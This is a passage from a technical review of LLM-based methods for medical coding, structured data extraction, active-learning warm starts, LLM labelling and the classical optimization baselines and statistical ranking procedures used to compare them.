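The fixed steps scored more than twice as high as PLM-ICD on rare codes and almost as high on common ones, but failed almost completely on injuries. Coding rules often require extra codes for how and where an injury happened. A search based on the patient's diagnoses is unlikely to find those codes, and the fixed sequence did not let the LLM search again. The agent did better because it could search the index of external causes, but it still missed many. Between 66% and 86% of the injury codes it missed, depending on the type, had never appeared in its search results, so improving the search would help more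 than improving the final choice of codes.

PLM-ICD's results partly reflect the hospital's coding habits. The gold labels in MIMIC include codes for conditions that the notes never mention. A classifier trained on data from the same hospital can learn to predict some of these codes, but an LLM that reads only the notes has no way to do so.

LLMs can also be trained on the task. In *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that two small Qwen models, when only prompted, reached a micro-F1 of at most 5.7% on the full set of ICD-9 codes, compared with 59.7% for PLM-ICD. They then trained LLMs on notes paired with the correct codes and rewarded them for a high F1, which made them competitive with specialized classifiers. The two prompted models had only 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, so the 5.7% doesn't show how well a leading model would do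 with prompting alone.

The form of the output may matter as much as the training. On the 50 most common codes, Motzfeldt and colleagues trained a small Llama model to write out the codes as text, and it reached a micro-F1 of 0.40. When they changed it to score every code, as PLM-ICD does, it reached 0.71, matching PLM-ICD.

### How errors add up across fields

Filling in a record means answering many questions about one text. If each of *n* fields is right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the whole record is right with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>:

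| Fields in the record | 95% accuracy per field | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 34 | 17% | 71% | 97% |
| 369 | almost 0% | 2.5% | 69% |

Errors are seldom independent, because some documents are harder than others. Suppose the LLM gets 99% of the fields right in half of the records and 91% in the other half. The average is still 95%, but 48% of 20-field records are fully right instead of 36%. At the extreme, if the LLM gets every field wrong in 5% of the records and every field right in the rest, 95% of records are fully right. If each record instead contained exactly one mistake, accuracy per field would still be 95%, but no record would be fully right.

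One missed fact can also make several fields wrong. *FinLifeBench* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven LLMs on rebuilding a 34-field customer record from simulated conversations with a bank. When a customer mentions a new employer, the record may also need a new salary date and income status. The LLMs also had to list each event in the customer's life with the conversation that first revealed it. They found 59% of these pairs after 15 conversations but only 45% after 300, and they often reported outdated information as current.

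Papers therefore need to report accuracy both per field and per record, to show how much a reviewer will have to correct and how many records are usable without correction. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026), the best of 21 models on text got 83% of values right but only 53% of records entirely right. The scoring was strict, counting "United States" as wrong where the gold label was "American". *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) reports a similar gap for insurance claims. Its system got every field right in 90% of the separate parts of a claim, but only 63% of claims had no errors in any part. Companies that sell AI products wrote both papers and included their own systems in the tests.

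When a record is very long, models can fail to produce a usable file at all. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models of the time on turning documents into structured records. For company financial reports with 369 fields, none of the 42 attempts produced a usable file. Some replies were empty, and others contained formatting errors or stopped too early. The length of the answer seems to have mattered more than the length of the document. The GPT and Gemini models got 81% to 87% of 13 fields right in credit agreements averaging 137 pages. Research papers had only 16 fields, but one was a reference list with over 100 entries, and 39% of attempts gave a valid file. Forcing the output into the right format made the overall results worse, partly because the providers' software rejected some of the more complicated forms.

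### One call per field

Asking about each field separately keeps every answer short:

1. Send the document with the definition and permitted values of a single field.
2. Repeat this for every field, and let an ordinary program assemble the record.
3. Check the record for contradictions, such as a single customer with a spouse, and send these to a person or back to the LLM.

Using a separate call for each field removes most of the formatting failures seen in long outputs, and a mistake in one answer can't affect the next. It also avoids asking for many features at once, as in the study of security comments described earlier. However, it costs more because the LLM has to process the document once for every field. Separate calls can also give inconsistent answers to related questions, so it makes sense to keep fields that depend on the same fact, such as employer and salary date, in one call.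 Ferguson and colleagues suggest dividing up large records for future research but did not test it, so a team would need to compare separate calls with a single call on its own documents.

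## How an LLM supplies the first examples for another learner

An active learner has almost nothing to base its first few picks on. Suppose one server configuration in ten is fast. Four random measurements miss all the fast ones 66% of the time (0.9<sup>4</sup>), and eight miss them 43% of the time. Even if all four are slow, the learner will still search for configurations that resemble the best of them. Later measurements can correct this, but they use up the budget.

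Text classifiers have the same trouble with rare labels. If 5% of posts are hostile, a random set of 32 has a 19% chance of containing no hostile posts, and a classifier trained on that set can't learn to recognize hostility. Many active learning methods pick the posts the classifier is least certain about, but the uncertainty estimates of such a poor classifier are unreliable.

An LLM can improve another learner's first examples by proposing configurations to measure or by choosing which texts people should label. It can also label the texts itself.

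### Proposing configurations

Senthilkumar and Menzies's paper on warm starts, which first appeared in December 2024, applies the idea to tables of software measurements. The eight rows below come from a longer table in their *From Brittle to Robust*, but the example treats them as the whole table. The software processes a stream of data. Its three settings are the data source's wait time, the number of splitters and the number of counters. Splitters and counters are two kinds of workers that handle the data. The engineer wants high throughput and low latency, or delay.

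| Row | Wait | Splitters | Counters | Throughput | Latency | Distance from ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 17 | 23,075 | 158.7 | 0.000 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 17 | 22,887 | 172.7 | 0.008 |
| C | 9 | 6 | 17 | 22,799 | 156.8 | 0.012 |
| D | 9 | 3 | 17 | 22,430 | 160.1 | 0.028 |
| E | 10,000 | 1 | 10 | 461 | 8,761.6 | 0.993 |
| F | 10,000 | 1 | 18 | 403 | 8,797.5 | 0.996 |
| G | 10,000 | 1 | 12 | 365 | 9,098.9 | 0.998 |
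| H | 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 310 | 9,421.0 | 1.000 |

The last column combines the two objectives into a distance. Each objective is scaled from 0 for the best value in the table to 1 for the worst, and the distance is the larger of the two scaled values. Row B is at 0.008 on throughput and 0.002 on latency, so its distance is 0.008. At the start, the learner knows the settings in every row but none of the scores.

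The procedure has seven steps:

1. Measure four rows chosen at random. Suppose these are B, C, E and H.
2. Sort the four by distance and split them. The number of "best" rows is the square root of the number of labelled rows, so B and C are "best" and E and H are "rest".
3. Write a prompt that gives the LLM a role and describes each column. For a numerical column, the description includes its name, median, standard deviation, and highest and lowest values. The prompt then shows the four rows, marked "best" or "rest".
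4. Ask for two better configurations and two poorer ones, in the same table format. Suppose the LLM suggests a wait of 10 with 6 splitters and 18 counters, and three others.
5. Replace each suggestion with the most similar recorded row.
6. Read off that row's measured throughput and latency.
7. Give all the labelled rows to the active learner, which chooses what to measure next.

Steps 4 to 6 might go like this:

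| Suggested wait, splitters, counters | LLM's prediction | Nearest row | Throughput | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 6, 18 | better | A | 23,075 | 158.7 |
| 9, 4, 17 | better | D | 22,430 | 160.1 |
| 10,000, 1, 17 | poorer | F | 403 | 8,797.5 |
| 9,000, 1, 12 | poorer | G | 365 | 9,098.9 |

The first suggestion leads to the best row in the table. The second, row D, was supposed to beat rows B and C, but it has a lower throughput than either. This does little harm because the learner re-sorts the eight rows by their measured scores and puts D in "rest".

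Two measurements go to configurations that the LLM predicts will be poor, because the learner needs both good and poor examples to find the boundary between them. Srinivasan and Menzies, who use the same procedure as a baseline, give this explanation. Their learner fits one simple statistical model to the best rows and another to the rest, then measures the row that most clearly belongs with the best. It could not do this well if the rest were all nearly as good.

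### Finding the nearest row

The distance between a suggestion and a recorded row depends on the scale of each column. In the example, waits run from 8 to 10,000 but splitters only from 1 to 6. Without normalization, a trivial difference of 20 in the wait would outweigh the largest possible difference in splitters or counters. Srinivasan and Menzies therefore normalize the columns before finding the nearest row. They also check that each suggestion has a valid value in every column.

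Even with normalized columns, a sparse table can give a suggestion the wrong scores. Suppose the LLM proposes a wait of 4,000 with 3 splitters and 9 counters. The nearest of the eight rows is D, with a throughput of 22,430. If the wait is 5,000 instead, the nearest row is E, with a throughput of 461. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how the software would run at those settings. A longer table has smaller gaps, but the gaps grow as the number of variables rises. Srinivasan and Menzies list this problem among the threats to the validity of their results.

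Mapping each LLM suggestion to the nearest row in the table lets researchers repeat thousands of trials without running any software. An engineer with a real system would skip this step and measure the suggestions directly. The experiments may therefore underrate a good suggestion that has no close match in the table, or overrate a bad one that lies near a good row.

The 2024 paper is also unclear about which rows can replace a suggestion. Senthilkumar and Menzies write that they "went back to the training data", but in their notation the nearest neighbour comes from *E*<sub>0</sub>, the rows they have already labelled. Read literally, the notation would make the LLM almost useless, because both "better" suggestions in the example would become row C and both "poorer" ones row E, and the learner would gain no new measurements.

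The original experiments probably searched the whole table, which is the more sensible reading and the one the later papers support. Srinivasan and Menzies map each suggestion to the nearest row in the whole dataset. In *From Brittle to Robust*, Senthilkumar and Menzies have the LLM work with the settings of the unlabelled rows, then label the one nearest to its suggestion. However, these later descriptions can't prove what the earlier code did.

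The answer also affects the budget. If the four replacement rows are new, the warm start uses eight labels, which is how Srinivasan and Menzies count it. The 2024 paper lists four starting evaluations and a total of 10 to 30, but it is unclear whether the total includes the LLM's four. If it doesn't, the LLM had a small advantage over methods that started at random.

### What the LLM adds

The LLM contributes a guess about which direction to move in. The four labelled rows in the example show that B and C are better than E and H, but not why. B and C both have short waits, many splitters and 17 counters, while E and H have long waits, one splitter and fewer counters. A program that treats the columns as anonymous numbers can't tell from these rows which differences matter. An LLM trained on text about stream processing may predict that a long wait at the source will hold everything up, and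 can keep the wait short while it varies the other settings.

This is why the prompt includes the column names, which Senthilkumar and Menzies describe as "waking up" the LLM's background knowledge. They also suggest that the LLM works out which dimensions matter and extrapolates along them, but it may simply recall common advice about settings with those names, and the procedure alone doesn't show which it does. Repeating the trials with the columns renamed *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>3</sub> would help to distinguish the two explanations.

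The LLM does not contribute the scores, so the engineer still pays for every measurement.

### Choosing which texts people label

With text, the LLM can pick from the items already in the collection, so there is nothing to map. *ActiveLLM* (Bayer, Lutz and Reuter, 2026) gives GPT-4 up to 200 numbered, unlabelled texts and asks it to list the numbers of 32 that would be informative and varied. An annotator labels those texts, and a small language model such as BERT trains on them. The LLM needs no labelled examples, so the method works before any texts have been labelled. In the experiments, each dataset's existing labels stood in for the annotator.

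The wording of the prompt affected how useful GPT-4's chosen examples were. On Twitter posts about cybersecurity threats, BERT reached an F1 of 67.8% after training on 32 random posts. When GPT-4 was told to think step by step and chose the posts, F1 was 72.1%, and it was 73.3% when the prompt also included the annotators' guidelines. Asking GPT-4 to explain its decision on every post lowered F1 to 62.7%, worse than choosing at random. Bayer and colleagues suspect that the long explanations took up too much of the prompt. The results varied a lot between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

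The benefit also depended on the task. In their 2024 preprint, *ActiveLLM*, Bayer and Reuter report that GPT-4's choices raised accuracy on film reviews from 56% to 73%, but by less than one percentage point on four of the eight tasks. The film reviews come from SST-2, a public dataset that GPT-4 may have seen in training. Bayer and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and designed the prompt using the Twitter posts partly because they are less well known.

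Speed is a clearer advantage. Conventional strategies retrain BERT after every few labels and then score the whole collection. They took between four minutes and 27 hours to choose 32 texts, and one run had not finished after 48 hours. GPT-4 took a few seconds, partly because it considered only 200 texts. A conventional strategy limited to 200 texts would also have been faster.

GPT-4's choices can also serve as a warm start for a conventional strategy. In the preprint, GPT-4 chose the first 50 film reviews. A strategy called *prediction entropy* then picked 25 more at a time, choosing those for which BERT's predicted probabilities were most evenly spread. This combination outperformed prediction entropy with a cold start until performance levelled off at around 100 labelled reviews.

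The journal version tests four strategies on the same dataset. Prediction entropy again did better with GPT-4's 50 reviews, as did *least confidence*, which selects the texts whose most likely label has the lowest probability. The plateau came at around 125 reviews this time. The other two strategies, one that selects varied texts and one that uses a more elaborate measure of uncertainty, did not gain this advantage. Bayer and colleagues attribute this to the two strategies' less severe cold starts.

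The two successes are not fully independent, because film reviews have only two labels, positive and negative, and with two labels prediction entropy and least confidence rank the texts in the same order. The experiment therefore shows a benefit for only one kind of strategy on one dataset. The size of the effect is still plausible, because better early choices should matter less as labels accumulate. GPT-4 on its own was also no better than random selection after about 100 reviews.

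According to its own explanations, GPT-4 avoids repetition and looks for ambiguous cases when choosing examples, but Bayer and colleagues note that there is almost no way to check this. They think the model may simply be good at finding examples of every label.

*LAUD* (2025) uses an LLM to build a balanced starting set. The LLM predicts a label for every text, and the researchers then collect annotations for confident examples of each label. This could help a great deal with rare labels. In the earlier example, where 5% of posts were hostile, 32% of the posts that the LLM marked as hostile really were. Thirty marked posts would contain nine or ten hostile ones, compared with one or two in thirty random posts. But keeping only confident predictions will fill the starting set mostly with easy cases.

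### LLM labels inside the loop

In late 2023, two groups went further and replaced the annotator with an LLM. *LLMaAA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained BERT to find names in Chinese and English text, and to identify family and other personal relationships between people. BERT started with 50 texts labelled by ChatGPT. In each round, ChatGPT labelled the 50 texts about which BERT was least confident, and BERT was trained again. After nine rounds, it had 500 labels.

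The method also needed 100 gold labels, which supplied worked examples for ChatGPT's prompts and helped reduce the effect of its mistakes. During training, the program gave less weight to any ChatGPT label that made BERT worse at predicting the gold labels.

| Method | Average F1 over three tasks |
|---|---|
| BERT trained on the 100 gold labels | 75.1% |
| ChatGPT labelling the test texts directly | 75.3% |
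| BERT with 500 ChatGPT labels, texts chosen at random | 75.3% |
| BERT with 500 ChatGPT labels, least confident texts | 79.2% |

When the texts were chosen at random, the 500 ChatGPT labels were no more useful than the 100 gold labels alone, so the gain came from choosing the texts well. BERT also became more accurate than the LLM that labeled its training data, which can happen when the LLM's errors are random. This advantage was smaller with better LLMs. On the Chinese names, BERT was 27 points more accurate than GPT-3 but only about one point more accurate than GPT-4.

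*FreeAL* (Xiao, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used no gold labels for training. GPT-3.5 wrote some labelled examples and used them as a guide to label the whole collection. A small model, RoBERTa, then trained on those labels. Such a model tends to learn the consistent patterns first, so labels to which it still assigns a low probability early in training are more likely to be wrong. FreeAL put a varied set of the examples whose labels RoBERTa rated most probable into GPT-3.5's prompt, and GPT-3.5 relabelled the doubtful texts. RoBERTa then trained on the improved labels.

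| Task | FreeAL, no human labels | RoBERTa trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film review | 94.7% | 94.9% |
| Subjective or objective sentence | 94.5% | 96.0% |
| Names in news text | 76.1% | 88.1% |
| Diseases in medical abstracts | 58.9% | 75.4% |

The film reviews are again from SST-2. The figures are accuracy for the first two tasks and F1 for the others. FreeAL came close to human labels when the LLM had to choose between two labels for a whole text, but fell far behind when the LLM had to find and classify individual words.

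Qi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Next Generation Active Learning*, classify FreeAL as a way to learn from noisy labels, which seems right, since the LLM labels everything. Despite its name, FreeAL is not really active learning because, as they point out, its small model never chooses which texts the LLM should label.

Qi and colleagues keep the selection step but replace the single LLM with five small ones that can run on a local computer. They call the method human-free, although people have to supply 50 gold labels to train a further model that combines the LLMs' answers. This model uses the probability that each LLM gives to each label and how often its answer changes when the question is repeated. The classifier also learns to avoid labels to which all five LLMs give a low probability, and gives less weight to examples where its prediction differs from theirs. On four text datasets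 with two to six labels, the method performed about as well as human annotation and better than any single LLM.

All these methods assume that labels are scarce enough to make it worth choosing carefully which examples to label. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, question this for LLM labels. They collected German TikTok comments about immigration and had GPT-5.2 label all 25,974 of them as hostile to immigrants or not, for $28. Crowd workers labelled 3,800 of the comments for $316. Classifiers trained on the full set of LLM labels did better on a separate test set of human labels than those trained on the crowd workers' labels.

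The comparison favours GPT-5.2 in one respect, because workers often disagreed and only one labelled each of the 3,800 training comments, while several labelled each test comment. But a project with little money has much the same choice between a few imperfect human labels and many LLM labels.

GPT-5.2's performance depended on how the researchers worded the task. It did well when asked the same two questions as the workers, whether a comment mentioned immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed them negatively. It then marked 21.8% of the comments as hostile, close to the 21.7% in the human test set. When asked a single overall question, it marked 30.2%.

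Hakimi and colleagues also found that active learning gave no reliable advantage over random selection, whether the labels came from people or from an LLM. This conflicts with LLMaAA's four-point gain. One possible reason is that an LLM had already removed the comments that weren't about immigration, so a random sample contained plenty of useful examples. Active learning might still have helped with a rarer label and an unfiltered collection.

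When labels cost a tenth of a cent each, a team can label everything instead of choosing which examples to label first. An engineer who has to run a test suite for each label can't do that, so they still need a good way to choose the first few configurations.

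## The classical methods used as baselines, and how a comparison is scored

An LLM's suggestions are useful only if they lead to better configurations than methods that don't use an LLM. In the software experiments, the main baselines are random sampling, Gaussian process models, the Tree of Parzen Estimators (TPE) and EZR. Each takes a fixed number of measurements and returns the best configuration it has measured. Simple baselines matter as much as sophisticated ones. *Can AI be Easy?* (2026), a paper about the EZR toolkit, cites several studies in which a complicated method's published advantage shrank after comparison with a carefully built simple method.

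### Random sampling

Random sampling measures rows chosen at random and keeps the best. The chance that 24 draws include at least one row from the top 5% is 1 − 0.95<sup>24</sup>, or 71%. The formula does not include the number of variables, so the chance is the same with three as with a thousand.

To be confident to a degree *C* of finding a row in the top share *p*, a researcher needs this many draws:

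*n* = log(1 − *C*) ÷ log(1 − *p*)

A random sample of 59 rows has a 95% chance of including at least one from the top 5%. In *How Low Can You Go?*, Ganguly and Menzies use this calculation to argue that a few dozen labels are enough for many software tasks. Their argument also assumes that scores are evenly spread, so that about 5% of the rows score within 5% of the best. If only one row in a thousand is that good, 24 random draws will find one only 2.4% of the time.

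### Gaussian process models

A Gaussian process model predicts the score of an untested configuration and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. It assumes that similar configurations have similar scores. A *kernel* function converts the distance between two configurations into a correlation, which is close to 1 for nearly identical settings and close to 0 for very different ones.

Suppose that server speeds average 100 requests per second with a standard deviation of 10, and that an engineer measures one configuration at 120. If an untested configuration has a correlation of 0.8 with the measured one, the model predicts a speed of 100 + 0.8 × 20 = 116, with a standard deviation of 10 × √(1 − 0.8<sup>2</sup>) = 6. If the correlation is only 0.1, the prediction is 102 and the standard deviation is almost 10. With several measurements, the mean and variance are:

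μ(*x*) = *m* + **k**<sup>T</sup>**K**<sup>−1</sup>(**y** − *m*)

σ<sup>2</sup>(*x*) = *s*<sup>2</sup> − **k**<sup>T</sup>**K**<sup>−1</sup>**k**

Here **y** holds the measured scores, *m* and *s* are the average and standard deviation before any measurements, **K** holds the covariances between measured configurations, and **k** holds their covariances with *x*.

An acquisition function then uses μ and σ to choose the next measurement. Senthilkumar and Menzies tested three in their 2025 warm-start paper. If higher scores are better, the *upper confidence bound* is:

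UCB(*x*) = μ(*x*) + κσ(*x*)

A larger κ favours configurations about which the model is uncertain. *Expected improvement* estimates how far *x* will exceed the best score so far, *f*\*, counting any shortfall as zero:

EI(*x*) = (μ(*x*) − *f*\* − ε)Φ(*Z*) + σ(*x*)φ(*Z*), where *Z* = (μ(*x*) − *f*\* − ε) ÷ σ(*x*)

Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and density of a standard normal distribution. A larger ε leads to more exploration. *Probability of improvement* is Φ(*Z*).

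These rules can disagree. Suppose that the best speed so far is 100, that κ is 2 and that ε is 0:

| Configuration | Predicted speed | Standard deviation | UCB | Expected improvement | Probability of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 102 | 2 | 106 | 2.2 | 84% |
| Y | 95 | 15 | 125 | 3.8 | 37% |

The first two rules choose Y, which will probably be slower than the current best but could be much faster. Probability of improvement chooses X because it ignores the size of the gain. UCB also chooses X if κ is only 0.5.

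Gaussian process models work well when scores change smoothly with the settings. They work less well when some settings are categories or when scores jump suddenly, as when a program slows sharply once it runs out of memory. SMAC therefore replaces the Gaussian process with a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It still uses expected improvement to choose the next settings to try.

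### Tree of Parzen Estimators

TPE searches for settings that are more common among good configurations than among poor ones. It sorts the measured configurations by score, splits them into a small best group and the rest, and estimates each group's density across the space. A *Parzen estimator* does this by placing a small bell-shaped curve over each observed value and adding the curves. TPE then looks for the configuration *x* with the highest ratio *l*(*x*) ÷ *g*(*x*), where *l*(*x*) is the density of the best group and *g*(*x*) is the density of the rest.

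For example, a configuration with a density of 0.30 under the good configurations and 0.05 under the poor ones has a ratio of 6, while one with densities of 0.10 and 0.01 has a ratio of 10. TPE ranks the second higher, although fewer good configurations lie near it, because poor ones are even rarer there relative to good ones.

The warm-start papers use the same name for the simpler learner described earlier, which models the best rows and the rest separately. In Senthilkumar and Menzies's version, each unmeasured row gets a likelihood *B* of belonging with the best and *R* of belonging with the rest. Their "exploit" rule picks the row with the highest *B* ÷ *R*. Their "explore" rule is meant to pick rows where both likelihoods are high and nearly equal, which requires a score such as (*B* + *R*) ÷ |*B* − *R*|. The published formula takes the absolute value of the sum instead of the difference,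 probably by mistake.

In *How Low Can You Go?*, Ganguly and Menzies treat LITE, a learner of this simpler kind, as a separate method from TPE. LITE reached the top rank more often than TPE at every budget tested. A warm start that beats the simplified version may therefore have beaten a stronger baseline than the original TPE.

### EZR

EZR compares distances instead of estimating probabilities. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Better Together, in the Right Order*, describe it as follows:

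1. Measure four random rows. Put the better two in the best group and the others in the rest.
2. Find the *centroid* of each group, an imaginary row with a typical value in every column.
3. For each unmeasured row, calculate its distance to the best centroid minus its distance to the rest centroid.
4. Measure the row with the lowest result and add it to the best group.
5. If the best group now contains more than the square root of the number of measured rows, move its worst member to the rest. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

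A row that is 0.2 from the best centroid and 0.5 from the rest scores −0.3. It ranks ahead of a row at distances of 0.1 and 0.2, which scores −0.1, even though the second row is closer to the best centroid. With 24 measurements, the best group never holds more than four rows, so its centroid can move quickly when EZR finds a better row.

A run takes about 0.04 seconds, not counting the measurements. The name EZR does not always refer to the same algorithm. In *What Should an LLM Know?*, Srinivasan and Menzies describe its core as a classifier with the exploit rule rather than a comparison of centroids.

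### The recorded tasks in MOOT

The *MOOT* collection now contains 127 tables, which range from fewer than a hundred rows to about 167,000. Of these, 106 concern software, and the others cover subjects such as sales, finance and public health.

The scores in the tables come from different sources. For many of the configuration tables, researchers changed the settings in a build file, built the program and ran its tests. The POM3 and XOMO tables contain the output of simulated software projects. Another 35 tables record how accurately a prediction program forecast activity on GitHub projects under different settings. These 35 are a third of the software tasks, and each has only five inputs, so a method that does well on them gains a lot in any count of tasks won.

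Storing results instead of programs ensures that research teams use identical values. It also lets them compare each result with the best recorded row, whereas an engineer tuning a new system doesn't know the best configuration and so can't tell whether to keep tuning.

The best recorded row may not be the best possible configuration, and the tables don't show how results would change with different hardware or a heavier workload. EZR and random sampling choose only recorded rows, so they avoid the errors that can come from mapping an LLM's suggestions to the nearest row.

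For *Which Optimizer, At What Budget?*, Ganguly and Menzies trained a random forest on each full table and used its predictions as the scores, because they worried that copying the nearest row's score would favour methods that stay close to recorded rows. But a forest can underrate an unusually good configuration by averaging its score with others. It may also help SMAC, which searches with a model of the same type.

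### Two distances from the ideal

The distance from the ideal in the stream-processing example is called the *Chebyshev distance*. It is the largest of a configuration's shortfalls, *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>*m*</sub>, on *m* objectives, each scaled from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). The other common score is *distance to heaven*, and lower is better for both:

Chebyshev distance = max(*s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>*m*</sub>)

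Distance to heaven = √[(*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + … + *s*<sub>*m*</sub><sup>2</sup>) ÷ *m*]

Distance to heaven is the root mean square of all the shortfalls, so a good result on one objective can partly make up for a poor one on another. The two can rank the same configurations in opposite orders:

| Configuration | Shortfall on speed | Shortfall on memory use | Chebyshev distance | Distance to heaven |
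|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Q | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Q is better by Chebyshev distance, and P is better by distance to heaven. Someone who needs the fastest possible server might prefer P, while someone with little memory might prefer Q. The two measures are identical when a task has only one objective, as in 13 of the 49 tasks in the 2025 warm-start paper.

In *What Should an LLM Know?*, Srinivasan and Menzies have EZR and the other active learners search by distance to heaven, but grade the results by Chebyshev distance. A learner can therefore measure two options and prefer the one that gets the worse grade. They chose Chebyshev distance as an independent check and acknowledge that using the same measure for searching and grading might improve the results.

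Both distances also depend on the worst row in the table. In the stream-processing example, latency ranged from 157 to 9,421. A rise from 159 to 173 makes responses 9% slower but adds only 0.0015 to the scaled shortfall. A few very bad configurations can therefore make important differences among the good ones look small.

Combining the objectives does not seem to hurt the search. Ganguly and Menzies compared EZR with NSGA-II, a popular method that keeps a varied set of trade-offs instead of optimizing a single number. On 81 tasks with several objectives, NSGA-II needed about 1,000 labels to match the median distance to heaven that EZR reached with 200. EZR also did better at 200 labels on three measures of the quality of a whole set of trade-offs.

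Papers often convert distances into a percentage improvement, where 100% means matching the best recorded row. They define 0% in different ways:

- In *How Low Can You Go?*, it is the average row in the table.
- In *Better Together, in the Right Order*, it is the median row.
- The formula in *Which Optimizer, At What Budget?* uses the result of random search with the same number of labels.

The best of 30 random draws is a much harder baseline to improve on, because it is usually better than an average row. The percentages therefore aren't comparable across these papers.

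### Deciding which methods tie for first place

Each method's result varies with its random starting rows, so researchers usually run it 20 times on every task. They then need to decide which differences between methods are larger than chance would produce. Most of the papers use the *Scott–Knott procedure*:

1. Sort the methods by their average score on the task.
2. Find the point at which cutting the list in two gives the largest value of (*n*<sub>1</sub> ÷ *n*)(*m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*)<sup>2</sup> + (*n*<sub>2</sub> ÷ *n*)(*m*<sub>2</sub> − *m*)<sup>2</sup>. Here *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the sizes of the two groups, *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are their means, and *n* and *m* are the size and mean of the whole list.
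3. Accept the cut only if the groups differ by enough to matter and the difference is statistically significant.
4. Repeat the process within each group until no further cut passes.

The methods left in the best group share the top rank. The 2025 warm-start paper sorts methods by the median, and *What Should an LLM Know?* sorts them by the mean. An occasional very bad run counts more heavily against a method under the mean.

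*Cliff's delta* measures whether a difference is large enough to matter. It compares every run of one method with every run of the other:

δ = (pairs in which the first is higher − pairs in which it is lower) ÷ (all pairs)

Two methods with 20 runs each give 400 pairs of scores. If the first method's score is higher in 230 pairs and lower in 170, Cliff's δ is (230 − 170)/400 = 0.15, just above the usual threshold of 0.147 for a small effect.

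A *bootstrap test* checks whether the difference between two groups of runs is statistically significant. It shifts the groups so that they have the same mean, then draws new samples from each with replacement, so the same run can appear more than once, and calculates the difference between the sample means relative to its standard error. Srinivasan and Menzies repeat this 512 times and treat the observed difference as significant if fewer than about 5% of the resampled differences are as large.

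With only 20 runs per method, the significance test is usually harder to pass than the 0.147 threshold for δ. By the standard approximation for rank comparisons, δ has to reach about 0.36 before the difference between two methods is significant at the 5% level. The 0.147 threshold matters mainly when a cut separates two large groups of methods, which together contain many runs.

*Better Together, in the Right Order* uses a rule that separates methods more easily. Srinivasan and Menzies treat two methods as equal only if δ is below 0.195 and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds no significant difference. As written, failing either condition is enough to separate them. With 20 runs each, two identical methods would fail the δ condition by chance about 29% of the time. A share of top ranks from that paper therefore means something different from a share based on the stricter procedure.

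### What a count of top ranks leaves out

A method's rank can change when another method is added to the comparison, even one that does worse. Suppose method A averages 0.10 and method B averages 0.14, where lower is better, and each has a standard deviation of 0.07 over 20 runs. An ordinary *t*-test gives a *p*-value of about 0.08, so they share the top rank. Now add method C, which averages 0.16. The best cut separates A from B and C. This comparison has more runs and a wider gap, so the *p*-value falls to about 0.01 and B loses its top rank.

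Adding a better method can also reduce how often the others rank top. When Srinivasan and Menzies added an eleventh method to their ten, random search's count of top ranks across 49 tasks fell from 23 to 19, EZR's from 34 to 32, and the leading LLM method's from 44 to 39. The average distances of these three methods did not change.

Ties are also very common. In the ten-method comparison, between six and seven methods on average shared the top rank on each task, so a method can collect many top ranks without being clearly better than its rivals. EZR, for example, had two fewer top ranks than the single-prompt warm start but a slightly better average distance (0.1953 compared with 0.1959).

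Small differences in performance can also produce large gaps in how often each method reaches the top rank. In *Better Together, in the Right Order*, a method that combines EZR with an LLM reached the top rank on 85% of tasks and EZR alone did so on 71%, but their average improvements were 75.8% and 73.0%. An engineer choosing between them needs to know the size of the gain as well as how often a test detected it.

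### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The result of a comparison should depend only on the part of the method that researchers want to test. For LLM warm starts, this means keeping several other things equal:

- *The number of distinct labels.* An LLM may propose two configurations that map to the same row, so a run with 28 requests can use fewer than 28 measurements. Methods that quietly use more labels have the opposite effect. Senthilkumar and Menzies report in *From Brittle to Robust* that SynthCore, which combines many LLM sessions, beats Gaussian process models and TPE. Srinivasan and Menzies later counted an average of 55 distinct labels per SynthCore run, more than twice the 24 they allowed other methods.
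- *The first examples.* Giving every method the same four random rows in each repeat removes the luck of the first draw.
- *The acquisition function.* To test a warm start, researchers should follow the LLM's examples and random examples with the same learner. Senthilkumar and Menzies did this for exploit and explore in 2025. Their Gaussian process models, however, always started from random rows, so the experiment can't show how well an LLM start would work with one.
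- *The number of independent repeats.* Every repeat needs its own random start, or the results will look more certain than they are.

The last point raises a problem with the 2025 results. In the only task where Senthilkumar and Menzies print the full ranking, all nine Gaussian process entries have a standard deviation of 0.00, while the other methods vary from run to run. The expected-improvement rule has a Chebyshev distance of 0.10 with 15 labels, 0.36 with 20 and 0.13 with 25. The distance with 20 labels is worse than the 0.18 of the median row in the table, even though the learner could keep the best of its 20 labelled rows.

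This pattern could come from a single unlucky run copied 20 times, or from a fault in the code. Either way, the statistical test treats these results as far more precise than they probably are. In the same ranking, one Gaussian process entry ranks below random-start exploit even though both have a median distance of 0.09. It isn't clear whether the other 48 tasks have the same problem.

### EZR against SMAC, TPE and DEHB

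*How Low Can You Go?*, which appeared at the software engineering conference FSE in 2026, is the usual evidence that EZR is a strong baseline. The December 2025 preprint compares simple methods with SMAC, TPE, NSGA-III (a successor to NSGA-II) and DEHB on *MOOT*'s 127 tasks, with 20 repeats. DEHB mixes good configurations to create new ones and uses cheap partial runs to discard poor ones early. Besides LITE and random sampling, the simple methods include LINE, which picks rows unlike those it has already measured. The table shows how often each reached the top rank:

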